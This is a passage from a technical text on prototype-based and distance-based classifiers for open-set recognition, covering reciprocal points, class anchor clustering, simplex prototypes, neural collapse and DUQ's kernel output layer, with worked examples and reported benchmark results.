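They also tried other losses, including the generalized LVQ cost with an added margin, which extends that method to deep networks. On 3,755 classes of handwritten Chinese characters, the distance-based cross-entropy reached an accuracy of 97.58%, the LVQ cost 97.36% and a softmax 97.55%. Learned prototypes therefore worked about as well as a softmax even with thousands of classes, at least when the prototypes started at the class averages.

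Like any softmax over squared distances, the distance-based cross-entropy gives flat boundaries between classes and does little to hold a class together. Suppose the prototypes are at 0 and 10, γ is 1, and an example of the first class is at 4. Its squared distances are 16 and 36, and its loss is only 0.000000002, so training hardly moves it. Yang and colleagues therefore added the prototype loss,

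L = −log p_y + λ‖f − m_y‖².

With λ = 0.01, the second term adds 0.16 to the loss for an example at 4 and keeps pulling it towards 0. This term resembles the center loss, except that the model also uses the prototypes to classify.

To test rejection, they trained a two-feature network on MNIST digits and then ran it on the CIFAR-10 test photographs, which it should reject. They tried two scores from the same network, the probability above and the distance to the nearest prototype. The table compares both scores with an ordinary softmax at thresholds that accept about the same share of digits.

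| Score | Digits accepted | Photographs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | 99.14% | 25.17% |
| Largest prototype probability | 99.21% | 96.31% |
| Distance to the nearest prototype | 99.20% | 99.99% |

The distance gives nearly perfect rejection, but photographs of animals and vehicles look nothing like digits. In *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison on a harder pair of datasets, training ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10 and using CIFAR-100, which contains other classes of similar photographs, as the unfamiliar set. The AUROC was 0.864 with convolutional prototype learning and 0.863 with a softmax. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the prototypes rejected 35.7% of the unfamiliar ones and the softmax rejected 31.9%.

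They suggest that prototypes that start near the origin may stay there, so that some known classes form clusters where the small-magnitude features of unfamiliar images tend to lie. Yang and colleagues started their CIFAR-10 prototypes at zero. Compact classes help with rejection only if unfamiliar inputs fall outside them, and the prototype loss uses no unfamiliar inputs.

### Reciprocal points

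Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, tried to make use of the small features that unfamiliar images tend to have. Instead of storing what a cat looks like, their network stores a reciprocal point that stands for everything that is not a cat. The farther an input is from this point, the more likely it is to be a cat. With dₖ = ‖f − Pₖ‖² for the reciprocal point Pₖ of class k, the probability is

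pₖ = exp(γdₖ) / Σⱼ exp(γdⱼ).

The sign in the exponent is the reverse of the one in prototype learning. On its own, this formula again amounts to a linear classifier. The method depends on a second term. For an example of class y, the 2020 loss is

L = −log p_y + λ(d_y − R_y)²,

where training also adjusts the radius R_y. The first term pushes each class away from its own reciprocal point, and the second keeps it from going much beyond the radius. The known classes then settle around the rim of a limited region, with the reciprocal points and, if all goes well, the unfamiliar inputs inside. The rejection score is the largest of the distances dₖ, and the classifier refuses an input when even this distance is small.

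Suppose cats lie around (5, 0) and trucks around (−5, 0), with the reciprocal point for cats at (−1, 0) and the one for trucks at (1, 0). A cat at (5, 0) has squared distances of 36 to the cat point and 16 to the truck point, so the classifier labels it a cat with a score of 36. An unfamiliar input at (0.5, 0) has squared distances of 2.25 and 0.25, so a classifier with a threshold of 25 rejects it.

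But an unfamiliar input at (50, 0) has a score of 2,601, far higher than that of any real cat. The classifier accepts everything outside a limited central region, so in an unbounded feature space its open-space risk approaches 1. An RBF layer, by contrast, accepts only a limited region. The second term acts only on training examples, so it need not keep the whole feature space bounded, contrary to the papers' argument. By a theorem in the 2021 paper, examples of the other known classes stay within the radius when training succeeds, but the proof does not cover unfamiliar inputs. With a ReLU extractor, the score can therefore grow without limit along a ray.

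For photographs of ordinary brightness, small features may matter more than rays. The 2020 experiment shows how much the second term contributes. It used 320,000 photographs of 300 types of aircraft, with 180 types for training and the other 120 as unknown classes.

| Training | Accuracy on known types | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 85.7% | 0.771 |
| Convolutional prototype learning | 84.5% | 0.791 |
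| Reciprocal points, λ = 0 | 84.6% | 0.646 |
| Reciprocal points, λ = 0.1 | 88.8% | 0.831 |
| Reciprocal points, λ = 1 | 86.7% | 0.817 |

Without the second term, reciprocal points were much worse than a softmax at rejecting unknown aircraft. Combining reciprocal points with ordinary prototypes raised the AUROC slightly further, to 0.841. On ImageNet-LT, which has 1,000 classes, some with as few as five training images, the same method reached 0.551 and the softmax 0.533, both close to the chance level of 0.5.

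The 2021 version relaxes the second term to λ·max(0, d_y − R), which penalizes only examples beyond the radius. It also adds a measure of direction to the distance and can generate training images to stand in for unknown classes. A generator network learns to produce images that a second network classifies as real but that lie about equally far from all the reciprocal points. The classifier then learns to keep those distances equal.

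With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and house numbers as the unfamiliar one, training with these generated images raised the AUROC from 0.932 to 0.966. But the AUROC fell to 0.909 when the network normalized real and generated images with the same statistics, and on MNIST such training eventually collapsed.

On the common test with six known and four unknown classes of CIFAR-10, the reported AUROC was 0.677 for a softmax, 0.827 for the 2020 method, 0.901 for the 2021 method and 0.910 for the 2021 method with generated images. The softmax figure came from earlier work, and Chen and colleagues considered that baseline hard to optimize, so they trained a softmax themselves. They compared it with their methods by the open-set classification rate, which is the area under a curve that plots the share of known images both accepted and correctly classified against the share of unknown images accepted.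 The softmax scored 0.838, the 2021 method 0.866, and the version with generated images 0.879. Both versions of the 2021 method led the softmax by much less than before, although the two measures are not directly comparable.

### The strong-baseline objection

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of the reported progress came from the special losses and how much from better training in general. They trained an ordinary softmax classifier for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images, a better learning-rate schedule, and label smoothing, which sets the target for the correct class slightly below 100%. They then applied the same improvements to reciprocal points.

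They also changed the rejection score from the largest softmax share to the maximum logit, which is the largest raw score before the softmax. Unlike the softmax share, the raw score reflects the size of the features. The table gives the AUROC on three tests. CIFAR+50 has four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 50 unknown ones from CIFAR-100.

| Method | Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet |
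|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax share | original | 0.677 | 0.805 | 0.577 |
| Largest softmax share | improved | 0.901 | 0.940 | 0.827 |
| Largest raw score | improved | 0.936 | 0.965 | 0.830 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images | original | 0.910 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| Reciprocal points with generated images | improved | 0.939 | 0.967 | 0.825 |

Across all six tests, the improved softmax classifier and the improved reciprocal points differed by an average of 0.0003. Most of the original lead of reciprocal points on CIFAR-10 came from comparing them with a poorly trained softmax classifier.

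Vaze and colleagues also built harder tests, in which the unknown classes are the same kind of thing as the known ones. In one, the model trains on 100 bird species, and the other species are ranked by how many labeled attributes, such as bill shape, they share with the known ones. On the more similar species, the AUROC was 0.793 for the raw score and 0.755 for reciprocal points. On similar ImageNet classes, reciprocal points were slightly ahead, at 0.740 to 0.728. At these scores, both methods still make many mistakes.

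The ImageNet test also casts doubt on openness as a measure of difficulty. Raising the number of unknown classes from 1,000 to 10,000 increased openness from 18% to 59% but lowered the AUROC by only about 0.006. Choosing unknown classes that resemble the known ones lowered the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.06.

The paper makes the stronger claim that accuracy on the known classes largely predicts how well a classifier rejects unknown ones. On the smaller tests, the correlation was 0.95. That figure overstates the relationship because it combines datasets from handwritten digits to TinyImageNet, and an easy dataset raises both accuracy and rejection performance whatever the method. The ImageNet experiment is better evidence because every network had the same known and unknown classes. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for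 less similar ones. Among ResNets of different sizes, it was at least 0.99.

The proposed reason is calibration, the match between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy. A more accurate network tends to be better calibrated, so its low confidence should be a better sign that something is wrong. But calibration concerns inputs from the known classes. Boult et al. had already argued in *Learning and the Unknown* that unknown inputs need not look uncertain to a classifier. If the dog's features lie in the middle of the cat cluster, excellent calibration on cats and trucks will not help the network reject the dog.

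The objection also applies more strongly to the losses than to distance scores. None of these tests included inputs very far from the training data, where kernel values have their clearest advantage over linear scores, so someone concerned about broken sensors or corrupted files may still have reason to prefer distances. But anyone proposing a new loss for rejecting unknown classes now has to show that it beats a softmax classifier trained with equal care.

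### One prototype per class or several

Yang and colleagues tried one to five prototypes per class on CIFAR-10 and found no benefit from using more than one. Accuracy was 90.70% with one prototype and between 90.37% and 90.67% with more. They suggest that a deep extractor can map even a varied class to a single cluster, which would make it unnecessary to have, for example, a prototype for each broad type of dog. For reciprocal points on the aircraft photographs, Chen and colleagues found that the number per class had little effect on rejection, which was slightly better with eight.

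Adding prototypes can also make rejection worse, because each one extends the region that the classifier accepts unless the radius shrinks to compensate. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (Negroni, Bestagini and Tubaro, 2026) found a case of this in networks that identify which text-to-speech system produced a recording. The networks learned 44 system families, and the test added 11 newer families that they should reject.

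Each prototype represents a small patch of a spectrogram, a picture of a recording's frequencies over time. Every few training epochs, the method replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training recording of the same class, so a person can look up which recording a decision is based on. The score used for rejection is the gap between the best-matching class and the second-best.

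| Prototypes per class | Accuracy on known families | AUROC | Unknown recordings accepted at the 95% setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.27% | 0.898 | 29.6% |
| 6 | 99.65% | 0.838 | 32.4% |

Increasing the number of prototypes from three to six removed about half of the errors on known families but lowered the AUROC for unknown ones by 0.06. This is an exception to the pattern that more accurate networks reject better. Negroni and colleagues suggest that extra prototypes cover more of the feature space, making an unknown system more likely to match one closely. A close match to a prototype of one class also widens the gap to the second-best class, which makes the recording look familiar.

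This comparison covers only two networks, both with more than one prototype per class. The gain in accuracy was also specific to a deep feature extractor. With the extractor cut off at an earlier layer, accuracy was 98.93%, 98.97% and 98.83% with one, three and six prototypes. For most classes, one prototype accounted for most of the decisions. The study is a reason to check rejection separately from accuracy when choosing the number of prototypes, but it does not show that fewer are always better.

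Some failures probably have little to do with the number of prototypes. With three prototypes per class, the network rejected 94.2% of the recordings from one unknown system, MiniCPM-o-2.6, but only 2.4% of those from another, Veena. It attributed 99.7% of the Veena recordings to a known system, Orpheus. Veena and Orpheus both build on the language model Llama 3B, so their speech may be similar in the features that the network uses.

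### The choice of score

The speech study also tested the most direct score, the largest similarity to any prototype. This score did substantially worse than the one based on the gap between classes, even though training had pulled each class's recordings towards its prototypes. This suggests choosing the rejection score separately from the loss.

Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, examined the question more systematically, mainly for prototypes fixed before training. They trained each network once and then compared many scores on the same features. One was the ratio

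U = (distance to the nearest prototype) / (average distance to the others),

which is low for familiar inputs. They prove that a threshold on U below 1 gives a bounded accepted region for any set of distinct prototypes. If A is the average distance from a prototype to the others and the classifier accepts inputs with U ≤ θ, then no accepted input assigned to that prototype can lie farther from it than θA/(1 − θ). With A = 10 and θ = 0.2, this limit is 2.5. With θ = 0.5 it is 10.

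The ratio therefore keeps the accepted region bounded, unlike linear scores and reciprocal points. On open-set tests with CIFAR and medical images, however, it typically did worse than methods that use raw class scores or the distance to nearby training examples. Distance to nearby examples may work better because it can reflect the shape of a class, which is lost when a prototype reduces the class to a point. The bound limits how far an accepted input can be from a prototype, but most unfamiliar images in these tests may lie within that limit.

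## Prototypes fixed before training

When a network learns its prototypes, they change at the same time as the features that gather around them. Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek (2019), in *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks*, point out that prototypes defined as class averages shift with every batch and need constant re-estimation. Prototypes that follow the gradient of the loss can also collapse together. Fixing the prototypes before training, as LeNet-5's designers did with their hand-drawn codes, avoids both problems because only the feature extractor changes. Even LeNet-5's simpler loss, the squared distance to the right prototype, can then be used without the prototypes collapsing.

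Fixed prototypes do not prevent feature collapse, however. The extractor can still map a dog onto the cat prototype, wherever that prototype is.

### Class anchor clustering

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2020), in *Class Anchor Clustering*, put one prototype, which they call an anchor, on each coordinate axis. With three classes the anchors are (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 10), and each pair is 14.1 apart. The network has one output per class, as with a softmax, but a final layer computes the distance dₖ from the output vector to each anchor. For an example of class y the loss is

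L = log(1 + Σ exp(d_y − dₖ)) + λd_y,

where the sum runs over the wrong classes and λ is 0.1. The first term compares distances and the second penalizes the distance to the right anchor itself. If the network maps a cat to (7, 1, 0), its distances are 3.16, 11.40 and 12.25. The first term is then only 0.0004, but the second adds 0.316 and keeps pulling. Because the distance is not squared, this pull is equally strong at any distance from the anchor.

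Miller and colleagues keep the anchors fixed only during training. They then move each anchor to the average output of the training examples in its class that the network classified correctly, so the final prototypes are centroids.

The rejection score for class k is dₖ(1 − sₖ), where sₖ = exp(−dₖ) / Σⱼ exp(−dⱼ) is a softmax over the negative distances. The classifier rejects an input if the smallest of these scores exceeds a threshold. The table uses the original anchors.

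| Input | Network output | Distance to nearest anchor | Share of nearest class | Rejection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cat | (7, 1, 0) | 3.16 | 0.9996 | 0.001 |
| Between cat and truck | (5, 5, 0) | 7.07 | 0.499 | 3.55 |
| Output near zero | (0, 0, 0) | 10 | 0.333 | 6.67 |
| Far out on the cat axis | (1000, 0, 0) | 990 | 0.9999 | 0.09 |

Unfamiliar images often have small features, which put the output near the origin, about 10 units from every anchor, as in the third row. The last row shows a weakness of the score, which grows very slowly with distance in this direction because the share of the nearest class stays just below 1. With a threshold of 1, the classifier would accept outputs as far as about 11,000 along the cat axis. It would easily reject such distant outputs if it used the plain distance instead.

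Miller and colleagues' loss reached an AUROC of 0.801 on the usual CIFAR-10 test and 0.760 on TinyImageNet, well above the softmax results of the time. Vaze and colleagues later beat both figures with a better-trained softmax, so the earlier lead is weak evidence that the loss itself was responsible. Miller and colleagues also measured how much the distances of known and unknown images overlap, on a scale where 1 means identical distributions. On TinyImageNet, their loss reduced the overlap only from 0.984 to 0.913.

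With the center loss, fixing the class centers instead of learning them raised the AUROC from 0.763 to 0.786 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.738 to 0.765 on TinyImageNet. With the paper's own loss, the gains were only 0.012 and 0.008, and learned centers did slightly better on house numbers. But the learned version needed an additional softmax loss to keep training stable, and training with fixed centers took about half as many passes through the data. The advantage of fixed centers also grew with the number of classes.

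### The regular simplex

The three axis anchors lie in a flat plane, where they form an equilateral triangle. Moving the triangle's center to the origin and rescaling it gives prototypes in two dimensions instead of three:

(1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2), (−1/2, −√3/2).

With three classes, each prototype has length 1, and each pair is √3 (about 1.73) apart, at an angle of 120°. In general, the prototypes form a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

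Kasarla, Burghouts and colleagues (2022), in *Maximum Class Separation as Inductive Bias in One Matrix*, construct maximally separated prototypes one class at a time. For three classes, which form an equilateral triangle, they start with the points 1 and −1 on a line, multiply them by √(1 − 1/4) ≈ 0.866, and place them at −1/2 on a new axis. The third class goes at 1 on that axis.

The C prototypes are unit vectors that add up to zero, and every pair has the same dot product c. Taking the dot product of the sum with any one prototype gives 0 = 1 + (C − 1)c, so c = −1/(C − 1). The angle between any two prototypes is therefore 96.4° for ten classes and 90.06° for a thousand, so with many classes they are nearly orthogonal.

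Equal spacing needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Suppose C points are all a distance D apart, with one at the origin. The other C − 1 points are then vectors vᵢ of length D, and since ‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² = D² as well, each pair has the dot product D²/2. If Σ aᵢvᵢ = 0, taking the dot product with vⱼ gives aⱼ + S = 0, where S is the sum of all the coefficients. Every coefficient is therefore −S, and adding them up gives S = −(C − 1)S, so S and all the coefficients are zero. The C − 1 vectors are thus linearly independent, which requires at least C − 1 dimensions.

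Kasarla and colleagues multiply the features by a fixed matrix of simplex directions and apply a softmax, so their network does not measure distances. To test rejection, they added the matrix to the improved training of Vaze and colleagues, a stronger baseline than the one used to test class anchor clustering, and scored each input by its largest raw score. The AUROC rose from 0.938 to 0.953 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.965 to 0.967 on CIFAR+50. Letting training adjust the matrix lowered accuracy on the known classes. These results are fairly good evidence that spacing the classes evenly helps a little when the network has enough dimensions to do so.

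### More classes than dimensions allow

With fewer than C − 1 features, one can only spread the prototypes as evenly as possible. On a circle, this means spacing them at equal angles. In three dimensions, mathematicians know the best arrangement for only a handful of points. Mettes and colleagues therefore start from random points on a sphere and use gradient descent to push each one away from its nearest neighbor. They then train the network to minimize (1 − cos φ)², where φ is the angle between an example's features and its class prototype.

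On the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, this method reached an accuracy of 65.0% with 100 dimensions, 63.0% with 25 and 51.1% with 10. Prototypes on the coordinate axes, which need all 100 dimensions, reached 62.1%. Using only the angle is a drawback for rejection because a feature vector of any length gets a perfect score if it points in the same direction as a prototype. The accepted region around each prototype is therefore an unbounded cone.

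In a crowded layout, some points are closer together than others, so it also matters which class gets which point. In a regular simplex, swapping two classes changes nothing because all the points are equally far apart. *Hyperspherical Classification with Dynamic Label-to-Prototype Assignment* (2024) keeps the points fixed and reassigns the classes among them during training. This method had the best accuracy of those compared when there were fewer dimensions than classes.

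### Neural collapse

Ordinary softmax training can approach the simplex without fixed prototypes. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) trained three types of network on seven image classification datasets, and continued after the networks had almost stopped making errors on the training set. The features of each class moved closer to their average, and the class averages, measured from their common center, moved towards a regular simplex. The weight vectors of the output layer lined up with these averages, so the classifier increasingly chose the class with the nearest average.

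Neural collapse draws together the features of training examples from the same class, while feature collapse also draws together inputs that the network should tell apart. Neural collapse helps explain why fixing the prototypes at the vertices of a simplex reduces accuracy only slightly, since training tends to produce that arrangement anyway.

*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) lists conditions for neural collapse, including equally large classes, training well past zero error, and at most one more class than there are feature dimensions. Many classifiers in use do not reach full neural collapse. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026) compared the class weight vectors of trained ImageNet classifiers and found that related classes lie close together in different types of network.

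Because of neural collapse, an ordinary classifier can reject inputs whose distance from every class average exceeds a threshold, and tight clusters allow that threshold to be small. But neural collapse doesn't describe where unfamiliar inputs go, and a classifier that wasn't trained on dogs may still place a dog in the cat cluster.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of a network trained on 100 ImageNet classes. Layers with stronger neural collapse were better at detecting unfamiliar images (a correlation of 0.77), but their features were less useful for learning new classes (−0.60). The layers also differ in other ways, so collapse may not be the cause. Harun and colleagues propose keeping features varied in the earlier layers and adding a fixed simplex layer just before the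 classifier.

*NECO* (2023) reports that the average feature vector of unfamiliar images becomes perpendicular to each class average as training goes on. This is encouraging, but many of these images could still have feature vectors close to those of cats, for example, even if their average is perpendicular to the cat average.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found the opposite effect when using center loss to tighten the clusters of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy rose, but the average AUROC over three unfamiliar sets fell from 0.948 to 0.937. Ray trained the rejection score on some house-number images, and one of the three sets consisted of other house-number images, so the result only partly reflects performance on unforeseen inputs. Harun and colleagues cite earlier work by Haas and colleagues as evidence that neural collapse helps detection, while *Beyond the Class Subspace*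 (2026) cites the same work as evidence of harm.

### What a fixed layout guarantees

Sharma and Mourya develop a theory of rejection for fixed prototypes, using a ratio score that keeps the accepted region bounded as long as the prototypes are distinct. They get more exact results for balanced layouts, where the prototypes all have the same length R and sum to zero. These results do not require a simplex, because balanced layouts exist in any space of two or more dimensions, for example as evenly spaced points around a circle.

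If one squares all the distances in the ratio, the accepted region of a balanced layout consists of exact balls, one per class. For a threshold ρ, let

g = (1 + ρ/(C − 1)) / (1 − ρ).

The ball for class k then has its center at g times the prototype and a radius of R√(g² − 1). For the triangle above and ρ = 0.04, g is 1.0625 and the radius is 0.36. The ball around the prototype at (1, 0) runs from 0.70 to 1.42 along the first axis.

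Another theorem limits how many unfamiliar inputs the classifier accepts. It assumes that their features, after rescaling to length R, point in uniformly random directions. With m feature dimensions and a threshold θ on the original ratio, the accepted share is at most

C · exp(−(m − 1)t²/2), where t = (1 − θ²) / (1 + θ²/(C − 1)).

For four classes and θ = 0.2, the bound is 17% in 8 dimensions and 0.0004% in 32. In a simulation with 5,000 random directions, the classifier accepted 10.5% of them in three dimensions, 0.9% in five and none in eight or more.

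Real features are unlikely to satisfy the assumption, because a dog's features tend to point towards the cats. Sharma and Mourya allow for this by adding Cδ to the bound, where δ is the largest departure from uniformity in any direction. With four classes and δ = 0.05, this adds 20 percentage points, regardless of the number of dimensions. A separate result gives a threshold at which the classifier accepts a given share of familiar inputs, but it requires a good estimate of how often those inputs have unusually high scores. In an example with 30 validation inputs per class, correcting for sampling error raised the threshold to 1, where the classifier accepts every input.

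They also trained ResNet-18 networks with only eight feature dimensions for five open-set tests, and the table gives the AUROC on each. The first two columns of results use the best of up to eleven scores for each kind of training, and the last uses the ratio score with learned prototypes. CIFAR+10 is like CIFAR+50 but with ten unknown classes.

| Test | Softmax training | Prototype training | Ratio score |
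|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR+10 | 0.871 | 0.826 | 0.639 |
| CIFAR+50 | 0.861 | 0.825 | 0.604 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known classes | 0.722 | 0.704 | 0.518 |
| Blood cells | 0.871 | 0.874 | 0.716 |
| Colon tissue | 0.853 | 0.824 | 0.820 |

Softmax training did better on every test except blood cells, where the difference was far smaller than the variation between splits. The ratio score, which has the guarantees, performed close to chance on CIFAR-100.

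In that test, fixing the prototypes lowered accuracy when there were 80 classes in eight dimensions. A fixed balanced layout reached 35.4%, while prototypes that started from the same layout but could move during training reached 61.1%, about the same as a softmax.

### Placing similar classes closer together

Evenly spaced prototypes place cats as far from dogs as from trucks. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this may keep the network from learning meaningful relations between classes. The case for placing similar classes closer together is strongest when there are few dimensions or training examples.

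Mettes and colleagues tried prototypes taken from word2vec, a method that gives related words similar vectors. With 100 dimensions, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 57.6%, well below the 65.0% for evenly spread prototypes, because some related classes were too close together. They then spread the prototypes apart while also favoring layouts that ranked the classes by similarity in the same order as word2vec. With five dimensions, this raised accuracy from 28.7% to 37.0%, because some classes have to be close together in such a small space and it helps if those classes are similar.

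Rao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Class Geometry as Supervision for Sample-Efficient Open-World Detection*, use class similarity in a training penalty instead of fixing the prototypes in advance. Each prototype is the average of a few labeled examples. The penalty is the mean squared difference between the distance separating each pair of prototypes and the dissimilarity listed for those two classes in a table, with both put on the same scale. The dissimilarities come from pixel differences between training images or from written descriptions of the classes.

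Their main test was to find parasite eggs in images. They measured mean average precision, which is 1 if the detector finds and labels every object without false alarms. With five examples per class, the penalty raised it from 0.066 to 0.076. It rose from 0.045 to 0.061 when the test included unknown kinds of egg, and from 0.063 to 0.156 for classes added after training. On everyday photographs, retraining only the classification layers with the penalty raised the share of unknown objects found from 7.5% to 11.9%, but retraining the whole network left it at 7.5%.

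The baseline did not constrain the distances between prototypes, so these results do not show that similarity works better than even spacing. Rao and colleagues also shuffled the table of dissimilarities so that it no longer matched the classes. Precision on added classes was then 0.166, higher than with the real pixel differences, so most of that gain cannot come from information about which eggs look alike. With five examples per class, the shuffled table gave 0.071 and the real one 0.076, which is modest evidence that similarity helps in recognizing known classes. They did not report how the shuffled table affected the rejection of unknown eggs.

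## The kernel output layer and moving-average centroids of DUQ

Each class prototype in DUQ is a centroid, updated during training as a running average over the training examples of its class rather than by gradient descent. Van Amersfoort and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier RBF output layers to unstable centroids and a loss whose gradients vanish. The running average is meant to stabilize the centroids, and a different loss is meant to keep the gradients from vanishing. The full method also has a gradient penalty against feature collapse, but the output layer can train without it.

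### From features to a kernel value

The feature extractor is an ordinary network without its last layer. For CIFAR-10 it is a ResNet-18 that produces 512 features. For FashionMNIST, a set of small gray pictures of clothing in ten classes, it is a much smaller network with 256 features. For each class k, the output layer multiplies the feature vector f by a trained matrix Wₖ, which gives a vector hₖ = Wₖf with n entries. It then averages the squared differences between the entries of hₖ and those of the centroid cₖ,

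qₖ = (1/n)‖hₖ − cₖ‖²,

and turns the result into the kernel value

Kₖ = exp(−qₖ / 2σ²).

DUQ predicts the class with the largest kernel value and uses that value as its confidence.

DUQ uses a length scale σ of 0.1 for both image sets, so 2σ² is 0.02. Mean squared differences of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 then give kernel values of 0.61, 0.08 and 0.007. If these are the values for cat, truck and airplane, DUQ predicts "cat" with a confidence of 0.61.

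Taking the mean over the entries makes the length scale comparable between layers of different sizes. A mean squared difference of 0.01 means that a typical entry is off by about 0.1. With 512 entries, this corresponds to a Euclidean distance of √5.12, or about 2.26.

Because each class has its own matrix, it also has its own space in which DUQ measures distance. Suppose cats have the features (1, 0) and trucks have (0, 1), and n is 1. The cat matrix can pick out the first feature and the truck matrix the second. Both centroids are then at 1, but a truck is one unit away from the cat centroid because the cat matrix maps the truck's features to 0. The distance between two centroids is therefore a poor guide to how well DUQ separates their classes.

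Van Amersfoort and colleagues chose a separate matrix for each class so that one class can ignore a feature that another needs, which they expect to reduce feature collapse. An input that is unfamiliar only in the ignored features can still go undetected, as it can with the learned matrices of LVQ. The matrices are also large. Ten 512-by-512 matrices hold 2.6 million weights, while a linear softmax layer on the same features has about 5,000.

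### One class against the rest

DUQ treats each kernel value as the answer to a separate yes-or-no question, whether the input belongs to that class. The target is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for every other class. The loss is the binary cross-entropy, added up over the classes:

L = −log K_y − Σ log(1 − Kₖ), summed over the wrong classes k.

For a photograph of a cat with the kernel values above, the terms are 0.50 for the cat class, 0.09 for truck and 0.007 for airplane, so the loss is 0.59. If the photograph showed a truck but had the same kernel values, the terms would be 0.93 for cat, 2.50 for truck and 0.007 for airplane, and the loss would be 3.44.

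Like LeNet-5's second loss, this loss keeps pulling on an example far from every centroid, but it needs no extra constant. For a cat with mean squared differences of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 to the three centroids, the loss is 25, whereas a softmax loss on the same distances would be practically zero.

### A pull that lasts and a push that fades

The logarithm of the correct class's kernel value undoes the exponential:

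−log K_y = q_y / 2σ².

The derivative of this term with respect to q_y is 1/2σ², which is 50 when σ is 0.1, however far the example is from its centroid. For a wrong class, the derivative of −log(1 − Kₖ) is 1/(1 − Kₖ) times the derivative of Kₖ, which is −Kₖ/2σ². The result is

−(1/2σ²) · Kₖ / (1 − Kₖ).

The minus sign means that training increases qₖ and so pushes the example away. The table gives the size of both derivatives at σ = 0.1. The last column shows the pull from a squared-error loss, (1 − K_y)², for comparison.

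| Mean squared difference | Kernel value | Pull to the correct centroid | Push from a wrong centroid | Pull with squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 50 | 975 | 4.6 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 50 | 77 | 24 |
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 50 | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 50 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.00000000001 | 50 | 0.0000000007 | 0.000000001 |

With squared error, an example that starts far from its centroid gets almost no training signal, although it most needs to move. Van Amersfoort and colleagues wanted to avoid this saturation. In DUQ, the gradient with respect to the output vector grows with distance from the centroid. The gradient of q_y with respect to h_y is 2(h_y − c_y)/n, so the gradient of the loss is (h_y − c_y)/(nσ²).

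The push has the same form, multiplied by Kₖ/(1 − Kₖ). It grows without limit near a wrong centroid and nearly disappears a few length scales away. The weak push at a distance does little harm, since moving a truck farther from the cat centroid achieves almost nothing when it is already far away.

Floating-point arithmetic limits the distance over which training can pull outputs toward their centroids. The paper's code, *Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ)* (van Amersfoort, 2020), computes the kernel value before taking its logarithm. In 32-bit arithmetic, values below about 10⁻⁴⁵ become zero, and the gradient disappears. This happens at a mean squared difference of about 2.1 when σ is 0.1 and about 0.5 when σ is 0.05, so the outputs have to start reasonably close to their centroids.

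### Centroids as running averages

The centroid update comes from an appendix to *Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017), the paper that introduced the vector-quantized autoencoder. This network encodes an image as a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest one from a stored list called the codebook, and reconstructs the image from the result. The best position for a stored vector is the average of the vectors it replaces, because the average minimizes the sum of their squared distances. The k-means algorithm uses the same fact. But a network in training processes one small batch at a time, and its outputs keep changing, so van den Oord and colleagues suggested an exponential moving average, in which older batches count for steadily less. (They did not use it in their own experiments.)

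DUQ assigns examples to centroids by their labels instead of by distance. For each class it keeps a running count Nₖ and a running sum Sₖ. If a batch contains Bₖ examples of class k, the update is

Nₖ ← γNₖ + (1 − γ)Bₖ

Sₖ ← γSₖ + (1 − γ) Σ Wₖf(x)

cₖ = Sₖ / Nₖ,

where the sum in the second line runs over those Bₖ examples. The momentum γ is between 0.99 and 0.999.

Suppose the momentum is 0.99 and a centroid with a single entry has a count of 10 and a sum of 20, which puts it at 2. The next batch has 12 examples of the class, whose outputs sum to 30 and average 2.5. The new count is 9.9 + 0.12 = 10.02 and the new sum is 19.8 + 0.30 = 20.10. The centroid moves to 20.10/10.02, or about 2.006, which is 1.2% of the way to the batch average.

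Keeping the count and the sum separately weights each batch by the number of examples of the class it contains. If the batch had contained only one example of the class, at 8, the count would be 9.91 and the sum 19.88, so the centroid would again move to about 2.006. Averaging the old centroid directly with the batch average would have moved it to 2.06, ten times as far. If a class is missing from a batch, its count and sum shrink by the same factor, so the centroid doesn't move.

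The momentum was 0.999 for both image sets. At this value, a batch loses half of its influence after 693 more batches, almost two passes through CIFAR-10 at 128 images per batch. Van Amersfoort and colleagues report that such a high momentum makes training stable and insensitive to the starting centroids. It also makes the centroids lag behind the features when the features change quickly.

If the network stopped changing, each centroid would settle close to the average output of its class. Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe this average as the solution that minimizes the loss. It does minimize the term for the correct class, which is a squared distance, but the terms for wrong classes also depend on the centroid. Suppose n is 1, σ is 0.1, and a class's matrix maps all of that class's examples to 0 and an equal number of examples from another class to −0.2. The centroid that minimizes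 the whole loss is then 0.021, slightly away from the other class. If the other outputs were at −0.4, it would be 0.0001. The average is therefore very nearly the best choice once the classes are well apart.

### Comparison with learning the centroids by gradient descent

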